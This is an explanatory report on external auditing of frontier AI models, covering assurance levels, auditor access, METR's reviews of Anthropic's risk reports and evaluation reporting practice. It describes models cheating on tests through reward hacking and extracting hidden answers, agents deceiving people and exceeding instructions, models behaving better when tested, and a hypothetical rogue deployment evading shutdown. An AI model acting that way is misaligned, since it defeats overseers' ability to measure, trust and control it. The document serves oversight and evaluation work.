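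The agent often had useful evidence and failed to use it. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. An analysis of its activations pointed to the input and output formats of such problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another tool, which altered the activations to make models more honest, led some models to admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating those faults. With this tool, the agent succeeded in only 22.3% of attempts.

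These results suggest that deeper access doesn't automatically produce a better audit. An ordinary customer account still may not be enough, because the most successful tools controlled the raw text the model received, which a normal chatbot doesn't allow. On the models that were hardest to audit, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a relatively small model, so a stronger agent or a human expert might learn more from the same evidence. The main results come from variants of a single model, Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers planted each behaviour through narrow training, which may have left clearer traces inside the model than a flaw that developed gradually would.

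### Four levels of assurance

An audit's readers need to know what the auditor checked and what the auditor accepted without checking. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to make this clear. Each level in the table includes the access granted in the rows above it.

| Level | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Example of a conclusion | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
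| **1. Limited** | Prompts to several versions of a model, reasoning traces, filters on or off; some documents; key staff; usually a few weeks | Most of what the company states | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Possible now; the best of current practice |
| **2. Moderate** | Some model internals; samples of logs and training data; incident records; interviews across the company; at least several months | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | The company's test results hold up when repeated, and it followed its own rules for this release | Near-term goal for the leading companies |
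| **3. High** | All models and training data; any process or decision; monitoring over several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has not carried out any undisclosed training above an agreed size | Not yet feasible |
| **4. Very high** | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections, with several independent audit teams | That nobody has found an entirely new way to evade the checks | The company complied with agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Not yet feasible |

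The big change comes between levels 2 and 3. Auditors at the first two levels can uncover mistakes and carelessness, but they would probably miss a deliberate, well-organised deception. At level 2, a company could show the auditor a well-run project while training a riskier model elsewhere. An auditor at level 3 would check the company's records of computing power for signs of the hidden training. Level 4 is for parties that start out as rivals, such as the United States and China in an agreement on AI safety.

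Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier developers, but they accept that a level 1 examination wouldn't qualify as an audit under some other industries' standards. At level 2, the auditor would also compare statistical patterns in outputs to confirm that the audited model is the one customers use.

The levels are a proposal, and nobody has measured how many more problems an auditor finds at each one. Sheshadri and colleagues' results suggest that extra access may help a lot with some flaws and not at all with others. The "taken on trust" column is still useful because it shows readers which of the company's statements the conclusion depends on.

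### Theft, trade secrets and dangerous information

Companies have good reasons to be careful about giving auditors access. Anyone who stole a model's weights could run it without the developer's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier AI companies have had research secrets stolen. Less obvious kinds of access can reveal secrets too, since researchers have worked out details of a model's size and design from the probabilities it assigns to words. An auditor who works for several developers might also carry know-how from one to another without meaning to.

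Some of the material an auditor might see is dangerous. A full record of tests for biological weapons might contain information about particular pathogens, and a model without safeguards could help a dishonest auditor commit a crime. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among the industry group's member companies, says that auditors may be unable to replicate a developer's tests exactly if the tests depend on trade secrets or on computer systems that the company can't safely share. Supervising auditors also takes staff time, and a long audit may delay a release.

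Most of the risk of theft comes from letting a copy of the model leave the developer's control, and auditors rarely need that. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let auditors run approved analyses remotely. Casper and colleagues describe a version of this in which auditors develop their tests on a mock model and then submit them to run on the real one. For more sensitive work, auditors can use a secure room at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends inspectors to nuclear facilities, where the secrets are at least as dangerous.

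AI developers can share confidential documents with auditors by using a practice from mergers. Before one company buys another, a small "clean team" may study the other company's confidential records while staying out of any decision in which that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. An AI developer could likewise show its most sensitive records to two or three auditors, who would report their conclusions to the rest of the audit team. Temporary accounts, logs of what each auditor opened, and contracts with penalties for leaks would add protection.

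Auditors also need to keep their tests secret, because a developer that can watch the tests can train its next model to pass them. Secure computing hardware can protect both sides by running the tests without showing them to the company or showing the company's model to the auditor. OpenMined, which develops software for this purpose, has tried the approach with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

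Charnock and colleagues conclude that companies can probably manage these risks, but they base this largely on experience in other industries, and AI has some problems of its own. Casper and colleagues say that no one has yet worked out how to design remote access that is secure but still flexible enough for a thorough audit. But they also point out that developers regularly try to hire each other's researchers, who may be more likely than auditors to take know-how to a competitor.

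A developer could still use security as an excuse to hide something embarrassing. Brundage and colleagues want an independent mediator to settle disputes over access quickly. They would also have the auditor treat a company's refusal to give access without a good reason as a bad sign, as financial auditors do.

### Why auditors need to talk to people

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents would be as useless to an auditor as none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said.

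At the online shop, the chatbot team and the database team each thought the other was checking customers' identities, so neither would have written down that nobody was. An auditor could read every document from both teams and miss the gap, but could find it in an afternoon by asking each team who did the check. Staff can also tell an auditor which of the million documents matter, or mention a warning that never reached a report.

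Chiodo is drawing on his own experience, and no experiment has compared audits with and without interviews. Staff can also be mistaken in interviews. If the people who wrote Anthropic's February 2026 risk report believed that the company's biological weapons filters were running everywhere, they would have told an interviewer so. An auditor therefore needs access to the systems as well as the staff.

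### Testing without an invitation

Many people test released models through ordinary accounts, without being asked to audit them. To see whether a model will produce something harmful, they usually have to ask for it, and the company's terms of service may forbid that. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies have suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal.

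Their informal discussions with colleagues suggested that the threat of suspension affects which flaws people investigate. Some researchers avoid the most sensitive subjects, wait for someone else to go first, or share their results only with close contacts. These accounts come from a small circle of specialists, so they don't show how common the problem is.

Longpre and colleagues ask companies for two kinds of safe harbour, which protect people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from lawsuits, and a technical one would protect their accounts. Without some check, a criminal could claim to be a researcher, so the company might let universities or non-profit organisations decide who qualifies, or it could continue to suspend suspicious accounts but give reasons and hear appeals.

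US law only partly protects outside researchers. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office refused to add AI trustworthiness research to the exemptions from section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans bypassing the digital locks on copyrighted works. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes an official explaining that such research falls outside the section's scope. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, the head of the office argued that the researchers' real difficulty was companies' control over access to their own platforms. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomed the clarification that the usual research techniques don't violate section 1201. However, researchers can still lose their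 accounts even when they haven't violated that law.

The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, told CyberScoop that this policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). A study of a chatbot's racial bias, for example, may not involve a security flaw.

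HackerOne (2026) launched its own safe harbour for AI in January. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith research, to grant researchers limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support researchers who face claims from someone else. The promise covers only systems that the company owns or controls. If the online shop adopted it, the shop could authorise tests of its chatbot, but it couldn't stop the supplier of the underlying language model from closing a tester's account.

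The leading developers have kept more control over who tests their models. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI selects members of its red-teaming network from applicants and may use some of them for only five to ten hours a year. In its policy on reporting security flaws, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to agree on the timing first.

Brundage and colleagues also favour safe harbours, provided researchers follow established good practice and remain liable for harm they cause. A safe harbour would protect someone who reports a way to bypass a model's safeguards, but it wouldn't give them access to the weights, training data or staff.

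## What happens in an external assessment, from agreement to publication?

Anyone with an ordinary account can test a released chatbot, but an outsider needs a company's agreement to test its unreleased models or read its internal records. The terms of that agreement affect what the public eventually learns.

### Five kinds of outside work

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of work the company asks outsiders to do: expert probing, independent evaluation and review of its methods. METR has done two other kinds, reviewing a developer's argument that its models are safe and assessing the risks from several companies' internal use of AI. The table applies all five to the online shop.

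| Kind of work | What the outsiders try to find out | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Expert probing | What specialists think the model can do | A consumer lawyer questions the chatbot about refunds and rates its answers |
| Independent evaluation | How the model performs on the outsiders' own tests | A testing company puts its own set of awkward questions to the chatbot |
| Methods review | Whether the company's tests are sound | A statistician checks how the shop chose and graded the conversations in its own tests |
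| Review of a safety argument | Whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion | A reviewer reads the shop's case that the chatbot is safe and looks for gaps |
| Company-wide assessment | What risks come from the company's use of AI as a whole | An assessor examines every AI system at the shop, including those that customers never see |

For expert probing of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI gave specialists a version of the model that answers any request, even a harmful one. The specialists tried their own biological scenarios from start to finish, then scored how much the model would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. OpenAI distinguishes this from red-teaming, which it uses to stress-test particular safeguards. The scores are informed guesses about novices, and watching novices attempt the work would be stronger evidence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs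 such experiments, comparing people who have an AI model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. But AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes these experiments as too slow to use for every danger.

In an independent evaluation, the outside evaluators choose the tests. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI had several organisations examine its ability to work alone for long periods, plan laboratory experiments, attack computer systems and deceive the people overseeing it. Those testing hacking and biology received versions of the model with and without safeguards, and several others could read its reasoning traces.

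OpenAI chose a methods review for gpt-oss, its open-weight model. It had fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible, to see what a malicious user could achieve after downloading it. Few outside organisations have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI spent several weeks showing assessors its methods and results. It changed the final procedure in response and published the recommendations it had adopted, along with its reasons for rejecting the others. Readers can therefore see what the assessors recommended and judge OpenAI's responses, although the assessors relied on the results OpenAI showed them.

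### How a government institute fits testing into a few weeks

In an account from before February 2025, AISI describes three tiers of testing designed to fit the short time available before a release. The first consists of automated tests that take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including quality checks and a written report. If the results are surprising or worrying, AISI moves to a second tier, which takes one to two weeks. In this tier, people develop new attacks, try to bring out the model's full abilities, and read individual successes and failures. A third tier, for large jumps in ability, can take several more weeks and includes full red-teaming by experts.

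This reserves the slow work for the models that seem to need it most. But if the automated tests miss a dangerous ability, nothing triggers the later tiers. AISI calls the reliability of these tests an open scientific question. Its red-teamers also usually try each scenario only once, which isn't enough to measure a failure rate.

AISI checks companies' claims and gives them feedback on their safeguards. It doesn't certify models as safe, because it considers the science too young for that. A developer that mentions government testing in a system card is therefore reporting that the testing took place, not that the model received official approval.

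### What the contract allows

OpenAI's assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviews and approves what they publish. According to OpenAI, the purpose is to protect confidential information and make sure the facts are right. OpenAI has also published sample clauses from the contracts, which few companies do.

The clauses' broad definition of confidential information includes the outputs of any unreleased model, everything an assessor produces with one, and the terms of the contract itself. An assessor who found a serious flaw before a release would need OpenAI's written approval to publish it. One clause exempts research based on the public version and ends most confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. By then, customers might have been using the model for most of that time.

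OpenAI has approved detailed reports by the testing organisations METR, Apollo Research and Irregular, so the company does allow publication. These reports don't show whether it has ever refused, because an assessor whose report OpenAI had blocked would also have to keep the contract confidential.

Some company review before publication is useful, because the company may spot a factual error or a detail that would help someone build a weapon. But a company with the right to approve the whole report could block a conclusion merely because it disliked it. METR's recent work tried two ways of limiting that power.

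### Four companies, one assessment

In February 2026, METR began a pilot assessment of AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR published the resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) on 19 May, and it covers 16 February to 16 March. METR wanted a process it could repeat at regular intervals, whether or not a company was about to release a model.

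METR first gathered information. Each company let METR use its most capable internal model or models and read the unedited reasoning traces. The companies also answered questions about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast their AI was improving. METR ran its own tests too. Its *Progress Report* (2026) lists six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight.

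METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which of their confidential information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report and, as a courtesy, sent the companies a draft a week before publication. The companies could suggest corrections, some minor ones of which METR made, but had no right to block the report. METR considers this a clear improvement on earlier arrangements, under which it had to submit some reports for approval.

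The assessment concerned what METR calls a rogue deployment, a group of AI agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR organised the evidence by means, motive and opportunity, asking whether the agents could start a rogue deployment, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards left them a chance to do so.

On means, METR found that agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. On motive, agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or went beyond their instructions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. But METR knew of no case outside artificial test scenarios in which agents had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power.

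METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running if the company had made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected this reassurance to weaken substantially within months as models improved, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

### What the four-company report could leave out

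METR acknowledges that its process was "not designed to provide robust accountability". A company could withdraw at any point before it approved the use of its confidential information, and METR would not have disclosed that the company had taken part. METR may have needed to offer these terms to persuade anyone to join. But they allowed a company that disliked its private report to withdraw without readers knowing, so readers can't tell whether the four named companies were the only ones that started.

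The companies could also remove or anonymise confidential details. METR promised to tell readers about a removal only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Several details that supported its main claims were removed without any notice in the text. METR's opening statement says that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. This resembles a financial auditor's opinion, but it would be more useful if METR had also marked each removal.

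The third weakness came from METR itself. It depends on good relations with the companies and says that this affected its decisions. It objected to relatively few removals, and it sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main conclusion. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so the report is of little help in judging which of the four has the weakest safeguards.

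METR left out a claim partly out of ordinary caution, because the evidence didn't firmly support it, and partly for diplomatic reasons. A reader therefore can't know whether METR would have been equally cautious about a flattering claim. METR stands by its conclusions, which were uncomfortable for the companies because they included the possibility of agents operating without permission.

### Reviewing Anthropic's argument

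METR's other recent work began with a document Anthropic had already written. For the 2025 pilot, the company gave METR its full sabotage risk report, the draft review by its internal Alignment Stress-Testing team, sample data from its tests, and internal evidence that Claude Opus 4 was below an important threshold for autonomy. The review ran from 20 August to 28 October.

METR also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm. One was that the company hadn't trained the model in a way that would quietly weaken a dangerous ability and make the model look safer in tests. Another was that the company hadn't withheld anything its own researchers would consider essential. METR couldn't publish the answers, but it wanted to check them by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system. METR managed to interview only one person before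 it finished, and found no substantial inconsistencies.

A simple request for details was more productive. Anthropic had initially said that its training put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning traces. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to write acceptable reasoning without changing what it does. When METR asked for more information, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer seems to have been unchecked rather than dishonest.

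An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant and 17 minor issues. The final version listed three significant and nine minor ones, some of them new, so Anthropic had dealt with more than half of the original issues. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low.

METR also assessed the passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, which gives readers who can't see them an outsider's judgment on whether the removals were reasonable. It considered how much was missing, whether the stated reasons were true, whether secrecy was worth the loss to the public, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements. It found the removals justified, but recommended summarising some information about how Opus 4 differed from earlier models, and Anthropic added some of this.

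### The second sabotage review

By February 2026, Anthropic had written a new sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6. It gave METR the full text on 11 February and received a draft review two weeks later. On 3 March it sent METR a revised report. METR published separate reviews of both versions and advised readers to use the first review, which showed what the reviewers thought before Anthropic made any corrections.

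METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) divides Anthropic's case into its main claims. For each claim, it grades the reasoning and the supporting information and states how far METR agrees. A "minor" issue is very unlikely to change the overall conclusion, a "significant" issue casts real doubt on a claim without overturning the conclusion, and a "critical" issue would probably overturn the conclusion. METR found no critical issues and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible.

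METR had two main objections. The first concerned Anthropic's tests for misalignment. A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual, and METR thought Anthropic had not investigated this enough. Other testing had revealed minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment missed. While measuring the two models' abilities, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and five in which Opus 4.5 did, although it hadn't used identical procedures to look for cheating in each model. METR was therefore uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests.

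The second objection was that Anthropic had little evidence about the limits of the model's abilities. Its main source was a survey of 16 employees.

Anthropic's revisions led METR to withdraw two significant issues and six minor ones. The significant issues were that Anthropic had concentrated on a single stage of training as the source of misalignment and that it hadn't specified which abilities a model would need to carry out sabotage. METR had already dropped or downgraded several other issues because of what Anthropic told it privately. For example, METR originally considered the lack of information about whether training rewarded models for seeking power a significant issue, but reduced it to a minor one after Anthropic shared more results from its checks. Readers learn that METR changed its mind but see little of the evidence that persuaded it.

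### A survey of sixteen people

The survey became the focus of METR's next review, which covered one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic argued there that the risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, because Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace even an entry-level researcher at the company. Most of Anthropic's automated tests had become too easy to settle the question, so it had surveyed 16 members of staff. The key question was whether, with modest improvements to the software around it, Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

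METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains why the answers provided little reassurance. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. All 16 people could have chosen it while putting the chance at 45%, which wouldn't support a claim that the risk was very low.

Five participants did not choose that answer at first. Three thought a replacement was likely within three months, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic messaged them to clarify what they had meant, and reported afterwards that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. Some of the five may well have misunderstood the question, but so could people who had given the reassuring answer. Rechecking only the worrying answers could make the result more reassuring but never less. METR saw summaries of the conversations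 and found no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

One of the five had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" but had counted the missing answer as a no. In the original version of its review (2026), METR treated this as a separate significant issue.

The survey's wording may have influenced participants as well. It stated that Anthropic would use the responses to decide whether the model had reached a higher safety level, and the key question appeared in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see". METR had also learned from its own experiments with software developers to distrust people's estimates of how AI affects their work.

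Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument, because Anthropic had ruled out only full automation. If AI carried out every experiment and analysed the results while people only chose the direction of research, research would not be fully automated, but it might go much faster, which could create the same dangers. Anthropic had also used AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as weapons research, without explaining why automation would become dangerous in AI research first. METR thought this was probably right but wanted to see an argument.

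METR concluded that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, but agreed with the conclusion based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a field of research. This is reasonable evidence for someone reading the review in May, but Anthropic did not have it when it released the model in February, so it can't show that the company had good enough grounds for the release. Without this outside evidence, METR would have asked for much more information and might have graded some of the issues as critical.

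METR sent Anthropic two versions of this review on 27 April. One covered the risk report as it stood, and the other took into account corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic was to explain that one participant had never answered the key question, and to add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. METR removed one significant issue and one minor one in light of these expected corrections. The other objections remained, because rewording the report couldn't add participants to the survey or make its answers more precise. For future surveys, METR recommended more participants, neutral wording and an option such as "below 1%".

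METR's review took about two months. On 7 April, before the review appeared, Anthropic published a separate *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview, a more capable model that the review did not cover.

### Were these audits?

METR's two kinds of work had different strengths. The table compares them using the elements of an audit.

| Element | Four-company pilot | Reviews of Anthropic's reports |
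|---|---|---|
| Object and scope | One kind of risk, at named companies, during one month | A dated version of a report, or one section of it |
| Criteria | Means, motive and opportunity, but no stated limit on acceptable risk | Anthropic's own claims, with defined grades for problems |
| Sampling plan | METR chose its tests, but the companies supplied the internal information | None; Anthropic supplied documents and answered questions |
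| Evidence trail | Private reports and some unmarked removals | Itemised objections and two public versions in 2026, but private correspondence |
| Independence | No company veto, but METR held back to protect relationships | Anthropic could veto the 2026 reviews and did not |
| Conclusion | Stated, with limits | Stated for each main claim and overall |
| Follow-up | A repeat planned for late 2026 | METR reassessed its objections after actual or expected revisions |

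The reviews come closer to an audit than the pilot does, mainly because they test stated claims and show their reasoning point by point. The pilot had the advantage of covering several companies' unreleased models, and METR itself chose which risk to examine. A reviewer who starts from a company's document may spend weeks on its argument and never think of a danger the company left out.

Sampling was the weakest element in both. METR could ask for information, but it could not draw records at random from a company's files the way the shop's auditor drew conversations. A single interview with a volunteer is a weak substitute. Most of the internal evidence therefore depended on the companies being honest and knowing what was happening in their own systems, as in the lowest of Brundage and colleagues' four levels of assurance.

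The risks of a narrow scope became clear in August, when Anthropic disclosed the eleven-month gap in its biological weapons filters. The Next Web reports that the company also raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". METR had reviewed the February report's section on automated research but not its sections on chemical and biological weapons, so anyone who took METR's review as a judgement on the whole report would have been mistaken. A wider review might still have missed the gap, since the people who wrote the report had overlooked the contractors' platforms.

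The two arrangements also handled publication differently. In 2026, Anthropic could have blocked publication of either review, but it let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none had appeared. In the four-company pilot, no company could block the public report, but each could withdraw without the public knowing it had taken part. A better agreement would let the assessor disclose that a review is under way and would not let the company block the report.

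### No outside review in August

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) goes some way towards this by setting terms for a full external review of a risk report. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationships with its staff, and must not depend entirely on work from Anthropic and similar companies. They receive the report with almost nothing removed and have 30 days to comment. They must keep confidential information secret, but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

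Anthropic has to arrange such a review only when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version leaves out so much that a reader couldn't judge the conclusions. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organisation, calls crossing that threshold a very high bar. Anthropic also decides for itself whether a model has crossed it, so the requirement for an outside review depends partly on the kind of judgement that most needs outside checking. METR's May review found that the company had not adequately supported its claim that Opus 4.6 was well short of automating research.

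Since 29 April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request an external review of any risk report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Mowshowitz notes that the Trust did not request a review of the August report, and thinks it should at least do so next time. The August report covers Model 2, which Anthropic uses only internally, so outsiders can't test the model themselves.

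External reviewers may not receive a risk report until a week after the board and the Trust do, when Anthropic's executives have already approved it. For now, the main decisions could therefore come before the review is finished, which would limit what it could achieve. Anthropic hopes eventually to have reviewers finish before the board and the Trust consider the report.

The August report did include a review by Claude. Anthropic gave an instance of its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft left out or misrepresented anything the company knew. The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes. The review first acknowledged a conflict of interest, since a Claude model was reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It described one section as more reassuring than the full record justified, and noted that some test material had leaked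 into training data after a safeguard failed repeatedly. It also disclosed that senior staff had disagreed about whether to raise the risk rating.

Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, which a company interested only in its image probably would not have done. It added that the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail, given more time. The third criticism was that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident, among the most informative about whether its models were aligned, when it could have published a general description. For the earlier sabotage reports, METR settled questions like this by reading the redacted passages and giving its opinion. For the August incident, the public has only statements from Anthropic and its model to rely on.

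## What must a report record for its findings to be relied on?

A report should let someone who wasn't present at the test understand what went wrong, check it and fix it. Auditors in government and business therefore write up each problem in a set form. Graduate School USA's *Audit Findings* lists five parts. The criterion is what should happen, and the condition is what the auditor found. The cause explains the gap between the two, the effect is the harm that results or could result, and the recommendation is the action that would correct the problem.

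Because AI systems change and their answers vary, the auditor should record the exact version tested and the steps that reproduce the problem. The auditor should also record a severity rating, an owner and a deadline, so that the company knows how urgent the problem is and who has to deal with it.

### One finding, written two ways

Suppose one of the six failures in the auditor's sample of 3,000 conversations with the shop's chatbot was a leaked address. The table gives invented examples of how the auditor might record it and how a busy red-teamer might note the same problem.

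| Part | Audit finding | Red-team log entry |
|---|---|---|
| **Criterion** | The chatbot must not reveal one customer's information to another | Blank |
| **Condition** | A customer mistyped an order number and received a stranger's name and address. The auditor repeated the request 20 times with test accounts, and the chatbot gave the details 14 times | "Asked about order 48213, got someone else's address" |
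| **Cause** | The database sends the chatbot any order without checking who is asking. The chatbot team and the database team each expected the other to check | Blank |
| **Effect** | Order numbers run in sequence, so anyone could collect addresses by trying one after another | "Privacy issue" |
| **Recommendation** | Make the database release an order only to the account that placed it | "Fix prompt?" |
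| **Version tested** | Release 4.2 with its live settings, filter on, 18 November | "Live bot" |
| **Steps to reproduce** | Log in as test customer A, ask where test customer B's order is going, then start a new conversation and repeat | Screenshot |
| **Severity** | High, because the attack takes no skill and reveals where people live | "Bad" |
| **Owner** | Head of the database team | Blank |
| **Deadline** | 25 November; until then the chatbot answers no questions about addresses | Blank |

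The log entry proves that the leak can happen, but an engineer who had only the log might respond by adding an instruction telling the chatbot to keep addresses private. The model already withheld the address in six of the 20 attempts, and a firmer instruction might raise that to 19, but the database would still return every order. An engineer who knew the cause could choose a fix that works whatever the model writes.

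Many language model failures have no known cause. If a chatbot invents a refund policy and the auditor can't tell why, the report should record the cause as "unknown", because a guess could mislead the engineers who try to fix it.

The report also has to state the finding separately from the audit's overall result, because a reader who learned only that the chatbot had met its 0.5% limit wouldn't know that a stranger could collect customers' addresses.

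### What was the test meant to show?

Evaluators can easily see whether a reply contains someone else's address, but it is much harder to establish whether a model could break into a company's network, because that result depends heavily on how they set up the test. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026), OpenAI asks outside evaluators to begin by stating which kind of claim they are testing.

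To find out what a model can do at its best, evaluators should give it the strongest harness (the software, tools and memory through which it works) that a capable user might reasonably build. To compare models, they should keep the harness, tasks, scoring and budget the same, even though a shared harness may hold some models back. A test of safeguards should use the strongest attack that a realistic opponent could mount.

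A report that mixes up these claims can mislead even if all its numbers are correct. On OpenAI's simulated computer networks, GPT-5.5 did better with a harness that condensed its earlier work so it could keep track of a long task. An evaluator using a simpler harness could still have compared GPT-5.5 with other models, but would have underestimated what it could do.

A report must also record how many tokens (pieces of text) the model was allowed to read and write. OpenAI cites a UK AISI test of hacking ability in which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest limit. An auditor with such a result can say what the model achieved with 100 million tokens, but not that this is the most it can do.

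Small token budgets restrict agents most on long tasks. The Decoder reports UK AISI's finding that an AI agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a human expert one minute, millions on a one-hour task, and billions on a one-week task. A limit that is generous for short tasks may therefore stop an agent long before it could finish a serious attack. In a separate study, AISI found that about 8% of its tasks were solvable only with a larger budget. The extra tokens helped newer models more than older ones, so a limit chosen for last year's models may now be too low.

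OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost of a success. If an attack works once in 20 attempts and each attempt costs $500, a success costs $10,000 on average. Readers who see only the 5% success rate could underestimate the risk, because a criminal gang could easily afford $10,000.

OpenAI has an interest in how others test its models. In its guidance, it asks evaluators to run at least a baseline test of them in Codex, its own coding agent. That makes sense for measuring what OpenAI's customers could do. OpenAI also suggests Codex as a possible shared harness for comparing different companies' models. For that use, an evaluator would need to check that Codex doesn't favour OpenAI's models.

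The wording of test questions can affect results more than the choice of model. UK AISI asked 17 text models and six speech models, in many different ways, whether they were human. The phrasing accounted for 26–37% of the variation in their answers, and the choice of model for 10–18%. A report that gives a model's average without any of the questions leaves out much of what produced the result.

### With and without safeguards

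A report should state how many times the model refused and which safeguards were on, because a refusal can look like a lack of ability. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argue that developers should publish results from both before and after adding safeguards, because each set can be used to answer a different question.

Researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 on chemistry questions chosen to indicate dangerous knowledge without triggering refusals. Both models answered 70–75% correctly. But when the researchers rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. Reporting only the first result would make the models look equally risky, while reporting only the second would hide how much o1 could reveal to someone who got past its refusals.

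Bowen and colleagues had no access to versions without safeguards, so they substituted the harmless-looking questions for the test they recommend. An auditor in the same position should report the result as an estimate of the model's knowledge, not as a measurement of what it could do without safeguards.

### Points earned by cheating

Models sometimes get a high score without doing the task, for example by finding a file that contains the answers. Researchers call this reward hacking. It has been a particular problem for METR's best-known measurement, the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a model makes six attempts at each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software. METR then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time a human expert needs for the task. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve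 crosses 50%, so a model with a two-hour horizon would succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours.

METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for cheating in the attempts. Several people then review the suspicious attempts before METR changes any scores. According to OpenAI, this review cut the estimate for GPT-5.4 from about 13 hours to about six. An audit that accepted the automatic scores would have counted cheating as ability and more than doubled the estimate.

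GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR evaluated in June 2026, was harder to measure. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) published three estimates, which depend on how it scored the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval | What the estimate assumes |
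|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model would not have solved those tasks honestly |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The remaining attempts are a fair guide to its ability |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated | Cheating shows the same ability as solving the task |

The estimates differ so much because few of METR's tasks are very long, and those few largely determine where the curve falls for a strong model. When METR excluded the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of the most informative tasks. It did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

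METR nevertheless concluded that Sol wasn't far ahead of the best existing models and couldn't fully automate AI research. It based these conclusions on other test results supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI progress. Both are reasonable evidence, but OpenAI is the company under examination, and the trend would help little if a model broke from it. An auditor in this position should say that the test failed to measure the ability and that the conclusion rests on other evidence, as METR did.

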